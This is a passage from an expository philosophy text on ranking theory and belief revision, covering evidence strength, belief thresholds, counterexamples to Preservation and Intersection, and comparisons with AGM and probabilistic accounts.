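The strength of a report is therefore how surprising the report would be if its claim were false, minus how surprising it would be if its claim were true. If Tom is in town, it is no surprise that the trader says so, so κ(X|A) = 0. If he is away, she must have mistaken somebody else for him. Suppose Sophia disbelieves to degree 1 that this would happen. The strength is then 1 − 0 = 1.

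Sophia has to make the same comparison for the postman, supposing that the trader has already spoken. If the postman is reporting what he saw, his report can be false only through a second mistake, so it adds another 1. If he is repeating gossip, his report is unsurprising whether or not Tom is in town, so it adds 0.

Independence also matters when a person builds initial ranks from general beliefs. Shenoy's example is a stranger about whom we know nothing. The belief that most Republicans are not pacifists gives rank 1 to every world where the stranger is a Republican and a pacifist. The belief that most Quakers are pacifists gives rank 2 to every world where he is a Quaker and not a pacifist. Shenoy adds the two functions, so if the stranger is both a Republican and a Quaker, his being a pacifist has rank 1 and his not being one has rank 2. On that supposition, we believe to degree 2 −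 1 = 1 that he is a pacifist. The addition would not be justified if both general beliefs came from the same unreliable book.

### Must the news be believed?

Many belief revision theorists have found Success too rigid, and in 1997 Sven Ove Hansson devoted a journal issue to alternatives. These are called non-prioritized revision because new information no longer automatically takes priority over old beliefs. That year David Makinson, one of AGM's founders, proposed screened revision, in which a person treats some of their beliefs as protected. If the news is consistent with the protected beliefs, they revise by it, and otherwise they leave their beliefs as they are. In the relational version, which beliefs are protected may depend on the news.

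Spohn's chapter in Hansson's volume argues that A↑n with a fixed n is a model of screened revision. The protected beliefs are those the person holds to degree n or more, and they are all true in exactly the worlds with a rank below n. News A is therefore consistent with them exactly when A is true in some such world, that is, when κ(A) < n. A↑n makes the person believe A under the same condition. If all reports had strength 4, Sophia would not protect her belief that Tom is away, which has degree 3, and the trader would convince her immediately.

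The match is not quite exact. When κ(A) equals n, the person gives up not-A without accepting A, as Sophia does on Wednesday, whereas a screened revision either accepts the news or changes nothing. A larger difference appears when reports accumulate. If a screened revision rejects the trader's report, Sophia's beliefs stay as they were, so the librarian's report on Thursday meets the same obstacle as the trader's did on Monday. As long as the protected beliefs stay the same, further witnesses can't change them, however many there are.

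Someone who prefers orderings could make rejected reports count by moving the A-worlds up one layer after each report. Sophia's four worlds form four layers, with t3 in the third, so two reports would make her undecided and a third would convince her. If she had never considered that someone else might be using Tom's flat while he is away, t2 would be missing from her ordering, t3 would be in the second layer, and two reports would convince her. The number of witnesses she needs would therefore depend on how finely she had divided the possibilities. With ranks, she needs four in either case, because t3 starts at rank 3 whether or not t2 is there.

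Success also has a good defence if AGM is read as describing what happens once a person has accepted something. The trader's words are then not yet an input to revision, and Sophia revises by A only when she decides to trust them. This makes Success almost true by definition, but it leaves out the decision, which is the hard part of her case. Alternatively, Sophia can revise by the proposition that the trader said she saw Tom, which she can accept without hesitation. An ordering of richer worlds can then make her believe A only after the fourth report. This has the same drawback as Friedman and Halpern's list of observations, since the ordering must rank all the possible mistakes in advance.

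Spohn answers both yes and no to the question of whether ranking theory defends Success. A theorist can reserve the word "revision" for A→n with n above 0, which keeps the postulate and makes what happened to Sophia a different kind of change, or can use the word more widely and drop the postulate. Most of the dispute is therefore about the word. The rest is about whether a theory of belief should describe evidence that fails to convince, and ranking theory clearly does more than AGM to describe it.

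Spohn argues that A↑n takes account of a person's other reasons even though it weighs the news only against their earlier disbelief in A, because those reasons have already shaped the disbelief. Suppose Sophia had no opinion about A until Tom mentioned his holiday (strength 2) and she saw that his shutters were closed (strength 1). Together these gave her a τ(A) of −3, so the witnesses' reports are weighed against both. If she later learns that Tom always closes his shutters, she can subtract the strength of that evidence.

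### Comparing with another belief instead of using a number

An input can also specify how firmly to accept the news without giving a number. In what Hans Rott calls two-dimensional revision, developed by John Cantwell and by Eduardo Fermé and Rott, the person learns that one proposition should be at least as entrenched as another, which serves as a reference. Huber applies this to Sophia's dry Tuesday. She learns that "it isn't raining" must become at least as entrenched as "forecasts are always right", which means that she trusts her eyes at least as much as the forecaster.

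The comparison does not fully determine the change. Sophia can satisfy it by raising her belief that it is dry or by lowering her belief about forecasts, and methods of two-dimensional revision differ on which of these happens. Huber regards the step from a comparison to a number as small but crucial, because a number determines exactly where the new belief belongs.

Like A→n, a comparison specifies where beliefs end up, so repeated comparisons don't accumulate. Suppose each witness's report requires Sophia to hold A at least as firmly as her belief that the bakery will open on Friday. Unbelieved propositions are at the bottom of the entrenchment ordering, so after the trader's report she must either believe A or give up her belief about the bakery. Either change meets the requirement, so the next three reports give her no reason to change anything else.

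She could weaken her belief in Tom's absence gradually by using another kind of comparison. The trader's report would require some belief of degree 2 to be at least as entrenched as Tom's absence, and the postman's report would require the same of a belief of degree 1. This works only if she happens to have beliefs at the right levels, and the input would no longer be about what the witness said. Comparisons do require less of her, since she can probably tell whether she trusts her eyes more than the forecast, even if she can't tell by how much.

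### What fixes the strength

Critics can reasonably ask why the trader's report has strength 1 and not 2. If Sophia may choose any number, the theory fits whatever she ends up believing. The formula for τ(A|X) partly answers this, because it determines the strength from her opinions about how easily the trader makes mistakes. But these opinions are themselves ranks, so critics can ask the same question about them.

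Huber measures ranks in witnesses. A person's grade of entrenchment for a disbelieved proposition is the smallest number of sources that would make them give up their disbelief, if they considered the sources independent and minimally reliable. Such a source is the unit of measurement, and a better source counts as several. Sophia's grade for Tom's being in town is 3, because Wednesday's report ends her disbelief. In *The Consistency Argument for Ranking Functions*, Huber uses these grades to argue for the ranking axioms, proving that the grades yield consistent beliefs, closed under logical consequence, exactly when they satisfy the axioms.

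Huber admits that real sources are rarely like this, and he treats the minimal sources as a theoretical construct. One expert may end a disbelief that a dozen sermons leave unchanged. A parent who has heard one child confess to drinking the red wine learns little more when another child reports that there is none left.

The construct raises two difficulties. First, there may be no smallest degree of reliability. This is minor, since any source can serve as the unit. If three people as reliable as the trader must contradict the postman before Sophia is undecided again, his report counts as much as three of theirs. Second, Sophia needs to know that the sources are independent, and she cannot judge this without the ranks they are supposed to measure. This difficulty remains. Spohn himself called minimal enhancements a disappointing way to measure ranks, and he looked for another in repeated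 contraction, which requires no strengths of evidence.

Even a successful measurement determines ranks only up to the choice of a unit. Doubling all of Sophia's ranks and the strengths of all the reports she receives changes none of her beliefs at any stage. Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn compare this with the problem in economics of comparing one person's utility with another's. If Sophia and Clara have no common unit, it makes no sense to say that the trader's report impressed them equally.

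### Jeffrey and Field

Philosophers had already had this dispute about probabilities. The standard rule for learning, conditionalization, makes the evidence certain, and Richard Jeffrey thought this too strict. In his *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey writes that if being a Bayesian means always updating by that rule, he isn't one. His own rule lets experience change the probability of A to any new value q:

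P′(B) = q × P(B|A) + (1 − q) × P(B|not-A)

Hartry Field objected in 1978 that q, the new probability Jeffrey's rule assigns to A, depends on what the person thought beforehand as well as on the experience. He proposed an input that represents the experience alone and in effect multiplies the odds of A by a fixed factor. Suppose a glimpse of a man in the fog triples the odds that Tom is in town. Someone who began with a probability of 1/4, which is odds of 1 to 3, moves to 1/2, and someone who began at 1/2 moves to 3/4. Two such glimpses take the first person from 1/4 to 3/4, in either order. Under Jeffrey's rule the order matters, because setting the probability to 1/2 and then to 3/4 leaves it at 3/4, while the reverse order leaves it at 1/2.

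A↑n corresponds to Field's rule, and A→n to Jeffrey's, but A↑n adds ranks where Field's rule multiplies odds. Spohn accepts Field's objection to Jeffrey and thinks ranking theory meets it more simply. But Jeffrey's rule is still useful despite the objection, because it determines what else should change once a person knows how confident they have become of A. People often know this without being able to separate the effect of the experience from what they thought before.

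Daniel Garber objected to Field in 1980 that someone who has the same glimpse over and over would become almost certain, although they learn nothing new after the first. The objection also applies to A↑n. One reply is that repeated glimpses aren't independent, so those after the first have strength 0. This is right, but it weakens Field's case, because the strength of a glimpse then depends on what the person has already seen and not on the experience alone. The number n describes the evidence by itself only when that evidence doesn't overlap with anything the person learned before.

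### Evidence in the form of a rule

Sometimes a person learns a rule, such as "if the party does not support the subsidy, Ms Smith votes for it". Bob already believes this in the weak sense of "if", so revising by it in AGM changes none of his beliefs. But w3, where she rebels, still has rank 5, and w4, where she follows her party, has rank 2. To accept the rule, he must make w3 more plausible than w4, which he can do by lowering w3 to rank 2 and raising w4 to rank 3, while w1 and w2 keep ranks 0 and 4. He still believes to degree 2 that the party will support the subsidy, but if he learns that it won't, he will now conclude that she votes for it. Gabriele Kern-Isberner's general method of this kind, c-revision, shifts all worlds that fulfil a rule by one amount and all that break it by another. An ordering of worlds could also accommodate Bob's rule by putting w3 ahead of w4. The original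 AGM operation can't, because it accepts only propositions as input, and Bob already believes the proposition closest to this rule.

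## An alibi for a suspect: what changes when belief requires more than minimal strength

Bob, Sophia and the others have so far counted as believing anything they held to a degree above 0. Sophia believed to degree 1 that Wednesday would be sunny, and this counted as a belief just as degree 100 would have. People often require more than this to call something a belief. Someone who leans slightly towards thinking a shop is open will usually say they don't know.

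Ranking theory can allow for this by replacing 0 with a threshold z, as Spohn does in his chapter in Hansson's volume. A person believes A if τ(A) is above z, disbelieves it if τ(A) is below −z, and otherwise has no opinion. A higher threshold gives a stricter notion of belief. Spohn thinks this accounts for the vagueness of the word "belief", since nobody can say exactly how firmly one has to hold something to believe it. A threshold above 0 also removes an oddity of threshold 0, which allows many degrees of belief and disbelief but only one way of having no opinion.

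The core now consists of all worlds with rank z or lower, and the person believes whatever is true in all of them. Their beliefs are therefore still consistent and closed under logical consequence. But they no longer satisfy Preservation, the postulate that a person who did not believe the news to be false keeps all their old beliefs.

### A witness for Paul

Philosophers already knew that Preservation fails for some unusual beliefs, such as beliefs about one's own state of mind. Someone with no opinion on whether it is raining may believe that they have no opinion, and they lose this belief on learning that it is raining. Preservation still seemed to hold for plain statements about the world until Wlodek Rabinowicz published a case against it in 1996, which Spohn retells.

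Suppose that a detective, Nora, believes, based on all her evidence, that Paul committed a crime. Then a witness gives him an alibi. This surprises Nora, but nothing she believed ruled it out. She accepts the alibi and stops believing that Paul is guilty. Her reaction seems reasonable, yet it violates Preservation.

Spohn first replies that the story seems incoherent. If Nora believes that Paul is guilty, she thereby rules out that a witness will clear him. So she disbelieved the news before she heard it, and Preservation does not apply.

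At threshold 0, this reply is correct whatever Nora's ranks are. As in Sophia's first revision, news can remove only beliefs that are no firmer than the disbelief it overturns. So if the alibi makes Nora stop believing that Paul is guilty, she must have disbelieved the alibi at least as firmly as she believed in his guilt.

### The same story with a threshold of 5

Spohn then gives Nora the following ranks and lets her accept the alibi to degree 6.

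| World | Rank before | Calculation | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 (guilty, no alibi) | 0 | 0 − 0 + 6 | 6 |
| p2 (guilty, alibi) | 3 | 3 − 3 | 0 |
| p3 (innocent, alibi) | 6 | 6 − 3 | 3 |
| p4 (innocent, no alibi) | 9 | 9 − 0 + 6 | 15 |

Suppose belief requires a degree above 5. Before the witness appears, Nora's degree of belief in Paul's guilt is 6, the rank of p3, so she believes he is guilty. Her degree of belief that he has no alibi is 3, the rank of p2, so she neither believes nor disbelieves this, though she leans towards it. Afterwards she believes in the alibi to degree 6, and her degree of belief in Paul's guilt has dropped to 3. She still suspects him but no longer believes that he did it. The news was compatible with her beliefs but removed one of them, so Preservation fails.

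The same ranks give different results at other thresholds.

| Threshold | Nora's view of the alibi before | Her view of Paul's guilt before | Her view of Paul's guilt after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | disbelieves it | believes it | believes it |
| 3, 4 or 5 | no opinion | believes it | no opinion |
| 6 or more | no opinion | no opinion | no opinion |

At the lowest thresholds she concludes that Paul is guilty in spite of his alibi. Rabinowicz's story fits only the middle row.

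At a higher threshold, Preservation can fail only for news that the person slightly disfavoured but did not disbelieve. Let G be the proposition that Paul is guilty. Nora stops believing G when κ(alibi and not-G) is at most κ(alibi) + z. Since she believed G before, κ(not-G) was above z, and κ(alibi and not-G) is at least as high as κ(not-G). So she can stop believing G only if κ(alibi) was above 0. News of rank 0 therefore never makes anyone give up a belief, whatever the threshold.

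With a threshold above 0, the order of the worlds no longer determines the result of a single revision. Suppose p3 and p4 had ranks 12 and 15 instead of 6 and 9. The four worlds would be in the same order, and Nora would still start with the core {p1, p2}. But after the alibi her degree of belief in Paul's guilt would be 12 − 3 = 9, so she would still believe that he is guilty. Two people whose ranking functions order the worlds the same way can therefore come to different beliefs after one change, whereas at threshold 0 this happens only after several.

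With a threshold, weak evidence for a claim can also remove a belief without changing the person's opinion on that claim. If Nora hears only a rumour of an alibi, with strength 1 in Shenoy's sense, the ranks of p1 to p4 become 0, 2, 5 and 9. She still has no opinion on the alibi, but her degree of belief in Paul's guilt has dropped to 5, which is no longer enough for belief.

### Raidl and Rott's rules

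Spohn wrote that he did not know what general laws revision and contraction obey when the threshold is above 0. In *Threshold-based belief change*, Raidl and Rott (2023) worked out these laws for finitely many worlds, using rules that make no change when none is needed.

- To revise by A, a person who does not yet believe A applies A→n with some n above z. A person who already believes A changes nothing.
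- To contract by A, a person who believes A applies A→n with some n between 0 and z. A person who does not believe A changes nothing.

As at threshold 0, the choice of n makes no difference to what the person believes after a single revision, because the new core consists of the A-worlds whose rank was at most κ(A) + z. In a contraction, the choice does matter. Suppose Nora merely has to stop believing that Paul is guilty. If she lowers her degree of belief to 5, the innocent worlds p3 and p4 move to ranks 5 and 8, and only p3 enters her core. She still believes that Paul has an alibi if he is innocent, in the weak sense of "if". If she lowers it to 0, p3 and p4 move to ranks 0 and 3, both enter the core, and she has no beliefs left about the case. Spohn had recommended lowering it to 0, which treats guilt and innocence alike, but Raidl and Rott point out that this also carries the greatest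 risk of losing other beliefs.

They compared these rules with the AGM postulates.

| Change | Postulates that hold at every threshold | Postulates that can fail above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Revision | Closure, Success, Inclusion, Congruence, Consistency, Superexpansion | Preservation, Subexpansion |
| Contraction | Closure, Success, Inclusion, Vacuity, Congruence, Recovery, Intersection | Conjunctive inclusion |

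Preservation is the special case of Subexpansion in which the first piece of news is a tautology, so Subexpansion fails too. Conjunctive inclusion holds if the person lowers the degree only to z, but can fail if they lower it further.

Suppose again that the threshold is 5 and that Nora lowers degrees to 0. The best world where B is false has rank 6, and the best world where A is false has rank 8. X is false in only one world, which has rank 12 and where A is also false. To give up "A and B", she lets in the worlds up to rank 6 + 5 = 11 where the conjunction is false, so she loses A but keeps X. To give up A alone, she lets in the worlds up to rank 8 + 5 = 13 where A is false, so she loses X too. She therefore loses A in both cases, but she loses X only when she sets out to give up A alone.

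### Worlds that are too close to tell apart

Raidl and Rott also describe these revisions without numbers. Someone who compares weights by hand and notices only differences of more than 5 grams can't tell 100 grams from 103, or 103 from 106, but can tell 100 from 106. So "too close to tell apart" is not transitive. The psychologist Duncan Luce introduced semiorders in 1956 to describe comparisons of this kind.

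Nora's worlds behave like the weights. One world counts as clearly more plausible than another if its rank is lower by more than the threshold. With ranks 0, 3 and 6 and a threshold of 5, p1 and p2 are too close to tell apart, and so are p2 and p3, but p1 is clearly more plausible than p3. A world is in her core if no other world is clearly more plausible. At first p3 is outside the core because p1 is clearly more plausible. The alibi eliminates p1, and p2 isn't clearly more plausible than p3, so p3 enters the core and she stops believing that Paul is guilty.

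Grove's spheres can't represent this because they make equal plausibility transitive. Two worlds that first appear in the same sphere are equally plausible. So if p1 and p2 are equally plausible, and p2 and p3 are too, then p1 and p3 must also be equally plausible.

In a semiorder, no world is clearly more plausible than itself. A semiorder must also meet two other conditions, in which x, y, u and v are any worlds.

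- The interval condition: if x is clearly more plausible than y, and u than v, then x is clearly more plausible than v or u is clearly more plausible than y.
- Semitransitivity: if x is clearly more plausible than y, and y than v, then for any world u, x is clearly more plausible than u or u is clearly more plausible than v.

The interval condition and semitransitivity both hold for any ranks and any fixed threshold. For the interval condition, if x's rank is no higher than u's, then x is clearly more plausible than v, because u is. Otherwise, u is clearly more plausible than y, because x is. For semitransitivity, the ranks of x and v differ by more than twice the threshold, so u can't be within the threshold of both.

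Conversely, Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved in 1958 that numbers with a fixed margin can represent any semiorder on finitely many things. Raidl and Rott use this to show that a semiorder produces the same single revisions as some ranking function with some threshold.

They also found the postulates that characterize these revisions. Two weaker principles, which correspond to the two conditions on semiorders, replace Subexpansion and with it Preservation.

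- Disjunctive rationality: if Nora would believe X on learning "A or B", then she would believe X on learning A, or she would believe it on learning B.
- Semitransitivity for beliefs: suppose she would disbelieve B on learning "A or B", and would disbelieve C on learning "B or C". Then for any D, she would disbelieve D on learning "A or D", or disbelieve C on learning "D or C".

Disjunctive rationality and the postulates that still hold imply that a person never loses a belief because of news they already believe. Under Preservation, the same was true of all news that the person does not disbelieve.

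A semiorder therefore contains enough information for a single revision, without the numbers. But as with AGM's orderings, revising doesn't produce a new semiorder for the next revision.

### Accepting and giving up no longer mirror each other

In AGM, the Levi and Harper identities define revision and contraction in terms of each other. When the threshold for belief is above 0, this works only in part, and Nora's case shows why.

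According to the Levi identity, Nora can accept Paul's alibi by first giving up the belief that he has none and then adding the alibi. But at threshold 5 she doesn't have that belief, so the first step changes nothing. Adding the alibi then reduces her core from {p1, p2} to {p2}, and she still believes that Paul is guilty. Revision by ranks gives the core {p2, p3} instead, so she no longer believes that he is guilty.

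According to the Harper identity, if she gives up the claim that there is no alibi, her new core should be the union of her old core and the core she would have after accepting the alibi. That union is {p1, p2, p3}, so she would lose her belief in Paul's guilt by giving up a claim she never believed. Under Raidl and Rott's rule, she changes nothing.

Both identities still hold if the person has the belief to be given up and lowers its degree to 0. When the threshold is 0, both hold without exception. Raidl and Rott conclude that accepting a belief and giving one up are separate kinds of change. To stop believing A, a person only has to make not-A plausible enough, with a rank of z or lower. To start believing A, they have to lower the rank of A to 0 and raise the rank of not-A above z.

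One could restore the identities by stipulating that a person simply adds any news compatible with their beliefs and uses ranks only for incompatible news. Raidl and Rott describe this option, which satisfies Preservation. But Nora would then believe in Paul's guilt after the alibi, so p3 would have to be at least 6 ranks above p2, when it was only 3 above before. The alibi is true in both worlds and gives her no reason to move them apart.

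The four Darwiche–Pearl postulates for repeated revision hold at every threshold, because Raidl and Rott's revision still shifts the worlds in two blocks and never weakens the person's belief in the news.

Booth and Meyer's stricter condition no longer holds. Suppose Nora holds X to degree 4 and raises it to 6. An X-world and a not-X-world that both had rank 4 now have ranks 4 and 6. At threshold 5 they are still too close to tell apart, but the condition requires the X-world to become clearly more plausible.

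These rules suit someone who wants to accept a proposition with as little disturbance as possible, but they work less well as an account of evidence. Under them, once Nora believes the alibi to degree 6, a second witness who confirms it changes nothing, because she already believes it. Under Shenoy's rule, the second witness would strengthen her belief, and it would be harder to persuade her to give it up if the first witness later withdrew the story.

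### Does the case refute Preservation?

Spohn doesn't think the example refutes Preservation. If belief can be more or less strict, "belief revision" can mean several things, and Preservation is true of the one with threshold 0. Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn (2013), in *When is an example a counterexample?*, point out that it is often unclear whether a case refutes a theory of belief revision or whether somebody has only misapplied the theory. An AGM theorist can say that Rabinowicz misapplied the theory, because Nora leaned against the alibi and this leaning was already a belief in AGM's sense.

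This defence is consistent, but if a detective would testify to Paul's guilt and merely doesn't expect a witness, it counts both attitudes as beliefs of the same kind. AGM then becomes a theory of everything a person is inclined to think, however slightly, whereas most people use "believe" for something stronger.

The defence is less plausible when the person had no inclination to disbelieve the news. In *Belief revision normalized*, Goodman and Salow discuss a fair coin tossed until it lands heads. Suppose you believe that this will take at most seven tosses, and nothing stronger. The first toss lands tails. You are now in the same position as at the start, so you should believe that it will take at most seven more tosses, or eight in all. You have lost your belief that seven would be enough, even though you had no reason to expect heads on the first toss.

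Raidl and Rott's model gives the same result if the outcome "heads first on toss i" has rank i − 1 and the threshold is 6. Tails on the first toss then has rank 1. Its rank must be above 0, because learning something of rank 0 never makes you give up a belief. So the model represents you as leaning slightly towards heads on a fair coin. Huber measures a rank by the number of witnesses it would take to end your disbelief, and for tails that number is zero, because you don't disbelieve tails. A ranking theorist therefore has to say either that ranks below the threshold need not express any inclination, which leaves it unclear what they measure, or that you should not have believed that heads would come within seven tosses. The case counts against the usual reading of ranks as well as against AGM.

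Goodman and Salow's other main example concerns evidence that builds up gradually. A bag contains either five red and five black balls or six red and four black. You repeatedly draw a ball and put it back. Each red ball multiplies the odds that the bag favours red by 6/5, and each black ball multiplies them by 4/5. If you ever come to believe that the bag favours red, you must have done so after drawing a red ball. Suppose the next ball is black. Together the two draws have multiplied the odds by 24/25, so you have slightly less reason for the belief than before the red ball, when you didn't hold it, and you should give it up. Yet you can't have believed that the next ball would be red, since even the bag that favours red gives black four times in ten.

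Under Preservation you would keep the belief after that black ball and each one that followed, until the run reached a length you had ruled out in advance. Defenders of Preservation can avoid this only by denying that you should have formed the belief at all. The argument applies to any belief that rests on gradually accumulating evidence, so they would have to say the same of a great many ordinary beliefs. This seems a better reason than the alibi to give up Preservation as a law of everyday belief.

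Not every alleged counterexample depends on a threshold. Lin's *Belief Revision Theory* adapts one from Stalnaker. Someone believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. On learning that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots, they give up their beliefs about those two but still believe that Satie is French. Then they learn that Verdi and Satie are compatriots too. This is compatible with their beliefs, since Verdi may be French, but they stop believing that Satie is French, because all three could be Italian.

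A threshold of 5 reproduces this if the person holds the belief about Verdi to degree 9 and the other two to degree 6, and the three beliefs are independent. After the first piece of news, the four remaining combinations have the same ranks as Nora's four worlds.

| Combination | Rank after the first news |
|---|---|
| Verdi and Bizet Italian, Satie French | 0 |
| All three French | 3 |
| All three Italian | 6 |
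| Verdi and Bizet French, Satie Italian | 9 |

The second piece of news rules out the first combination, and the person gives up the belief about Satie, as Nora gave up hers about Paul. But if the person held all three beliefs equally firmly, no threshold would give this result. All three being Italian requires two of the original beliefs to be wrong, while all three being French requires only one. The two possibilities therefore differ by the degree of a single belief, which is above the threshold by assumption, so the person would conclude that all three are French. Goodman and Salow regard this conclusion as reasonable and don't think the case is decisive against AGM. Defending Lin's verdict for equally firm beliefs would require saying that the two possibilities can't be compared, which neither ranks nor AGM's orderings allow.

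### A threshold for probability

The more familiar definition of belief sets the threshold in terms of probability, so that a person believes whatever is probable enough. Philosophers call this the Lockean thesis. It leads to the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg raised in 1961. In a large enough lottery, you believe of each ticket that it will lose, but you also believe that one will win, so your beliefs are inconsistent.

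Spohn sees it as an advantage of ranking theory that a threshold for ranks keeps the thesis and avoids the paradox, since a conjunction is believed as firmly as the weaker of its parts. But if you regard the tickets as equally likely to win, all the outcomes must have the same rank. At least one outcome must have rank 0, so all of them do, and you have no opinion about whether any particular ticket will lose, however large the lottery is. Yet many people would say they believe their ticket will lose.

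When belief is defined by a probability threshold, you can also lose beliefs in ways that ranks exclude. *Two Approaches to Belief Revision* (Shear and Fitelson, 2018) compares AGM with the Lockean thesis for someone who learns by conditionalization, and shows that learning something you already believe can make you give up another belief. Suppose you believe whatever has a probability of at least 0.9, and that E and X are both true with probability 0.8, only E with probability 0.1, and only X with probability 0.1. You believe both E and X, since each has probability 0.9. If you learn E, the probability of X drops to 0.8/0.9, about 0.89, and you stop believing X.

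They also find the threshold above which the news can never turn your belief in X into disbelief. If E and X each have at least probability t, the probability of X given E is at least (2t − 1)/t. To disbelieve X after learning E, you need this probability to be 1 − t or lower. Both are possible together only if

(2t − 1)/t ≤ 1 − t, that is, t² + t − 1 ≤ 0

The largest t that satisfies this is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62, the inverse of the golden ratio. If t is higher, learning something you already believed may make you stop believing X, but it won't make you believe that X is false.

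Goodman and Salow keep probability but avoid the paradox with a different rule. You rank the possible states by probability and take them from the most probable down until their total probability reaches the threshold, including any states tied with the last one. You then believe that the actual state is among them. Your beliefs are consistent, and in the lottery you have no belief about any ticket, as in ranking theory. Their earlier paper *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) proves that under this rule Preservation can fail, but learning something you already believe never makes you give up a belief.

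The rule still differs from ranks with a threshold, because such news can give you new beliefs under it. In the coin example with a threshold of 0.99, you believe that it will take at most seven tosses, since the probability of this is 127/128, about 0.992. You don't yet believe that it will take at most six, since the probability of that is only 63/64, about 0.984. Then somebody who watched tells you that it took at most seven. The probability of at most six rises to 126/127, about 0.992, and you come to believe that too. With ranks you would gain no new belief, because the news is true in every world of your core and does not change the distances between those worlds.

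## Two African capitals: what giving up beliefs one after another shows about the numbers

Raising the threshold for belief makes Preservation fail, but Intersection, one of the eight contraction postulates, holds at every threshold. Under Intersection, if a belief survives giving up A and also survives giving up B, it survives giving up "A and B". The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued against this postulate in his 1999 textbook on belief change, using a story about a geography lesson. In this section, any degree above 0 again counts as belief.

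Lena, a pupil, believes that Accra is a national capital (A) and that Bangui is one (B). She therefore also believes that at least one of them is a capital. Hansson describes three ways her lesson might go.

- The teacher asks for an African capital, Lena says "Accra", and the teacher looks at her angrily without a word. She stops believing A. She still believes B, and so still believes that at least one of the two cities is a capital.
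- She says "Bangui" instead and gets the same look. She stops believing B but keeps A, and with it the belief that at least one is a capital.
- The teacher asks for two capitals, and she says "Accra and Bangui". After the same look she loses confidence in her answer, "A and B". Since she believed both parts equally firmly, she can't choose between them and gives up both. According to Hansson, she now no longer believes that even one of them is a capital.

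The belief that at least one city is a capital thus survives giving up A and survives giving up B, but does not survive giving up "A and B". If Hansson is right about the two-city answer, Intersection is false.

### What the teacher's look could mean

Suppose Lena gives rank 0 to the world where both cities are capitals, rank 1 to each world where only one is, and rank 2 to the world where neither is. To give up a belief, she lowers the ranks of all the worlds where it is false by the same amount, until the lowest reaches 0.

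| World | Before | Gives up A | Gives up B | Gives up "A and B" | Gives up A, then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 (both are capitals) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c2 (only Accra) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c3 (only Bangui) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c4 (neither) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Degree of belief that at least one is a capital | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When she gives up "A and B", she stops believing A and stops believing B, but she still believes to degree 1 that at least one of them is true, as Intersection requires. She loses that belief only in the last column, where she makes two changes in a row.

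In his chapter of Hansson's volume, Spohn replies that the story mixes several kinds of change. Most people would take an angry look to mean that the answer is wrong. Lena would then be revising her beliefs, not contracting them. She would revise by not-A after "Accra", by not-B after "Bangui", and by "neither is a capital" after naming both. Hansson's verdicts are all correct for these revisions, but Intersection doesn't apply to revisions. Spohn thinks people constantly confuse ceasing to believe something with believing it false.

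Suppose instead that the look only makes her unsure. She may then doubt the two-city answer as a whole, which is the contraction by "A and B". She may also doubt both parts at once. Spohn (2010), in *Multiple contraction revisited*, proposes that a person who gives up several beliefs together should keep exactly the beliefs they would keep in each of the separate contractions. Lena would keep B if she gave up only A, and A if she gave up only B. In both cases she would still believe that at least one is a capital, so she keeps that belief when she doubts both parts at once. Or she may doubt first one part and then the other, as in the last column. Only this third case leaves her with the beliefs Hansson says she ends up with.

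Doubting the whole answer has the same result here as doubting both parts only because Lena believes A and B equally firmly. If c2, c3 and c4 had ranks 1, 2 and 3, she would believe B to degree 1 and A to degree 2. Giving up "A and B" would then remove only her belief in B, whereas giving up both parts would remove both beliefs.

Hansson could answer that he specified what Lena gives up, namely "A and B", and that this is a single contraction, but then his verdict is hard to defend. The look gives her reason to think that something may be wrong with a two-part answer, and one mistake is enough to explain the look. If she also stops believing that at least one part is right, she must be taking the look as a reason to doubt each city separately. Spohn's reply therefore seems right about this case, but it makes such stories harder to use as tests, because we can't know which postulate a story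 tests unless we know exactly what the person gave up, and we can't learn that from an angry look.

### The rank of the last world

The result of Lena's two contractions in a row depends on the exact rank of c4, the world where neither city is a capital. Suppose that rank is 3 instead of 2. Her worlds are still in the same order, so any one contraction or revision gives her the same beliefs as before. When she gives up A, c3 falls to 0 and c4 to 2. When she then gives up B, c2 and c4 each fall by 1. This leaves c4 at rank 1, so she still believes that at least one of the two cities is a capital.

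| Ranks of c1, c2, c3 and c4 | After giving up A, then B | After giving up B, then A | What she still believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | At least one is a capital. |
| 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Nothing about the two cities |
| 0, 2, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | If she gave up A first: if Accra is a capital, so is Bangui. If she gave up B first: if Bangui is, so is Accra. |
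| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | The same as in the row above |

The differences have to do with her reasons. With the ranks 0, 1, 1 and 2, she believes that at least one city is a capital only because she believes A and B, which contribute 1 each, so she has no reason left once she gives up both. With the ranks 0, 1, 1 and 3, she has another reason. Perhaps she remembers the teacher saying that one of the two was a capital, but not which. With the ranks 0, 2, 2 and 3, the degrees of A and B add up to 4, but she believes only to degree 3 that at least one is true, so her two beliefs partly rest on the same reason. She may have copied both names from one page of an old notebook, in which case a mistake about one city makes a mistake about the other less surprising.

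With the ranks 0, 1, 1 and 1, a single contraction is enough to see the difference. If Lena gives up A, both c3 and c4 enter her core, so she loses B as well. These ranks order the worlds differently from the other three rankings, which all put c1 first, c2 and c3 level, and c4 last.

In general, let c2, c3 and c4 have ranks a, b and r, with r at least as high as a and b. Giving up A lowers c3 to 0 and c4 to r − b. Giving up B then lowers c2 and c4 together until at least one of them reaches 0. If r is greater than a + b, only c2 reaches 0. If r is less than a + b, only c4 does. If they are equal, both do. An observer who sees only which beliefs Lena has left can therefore tell whether r is above, below or equal to a + b.

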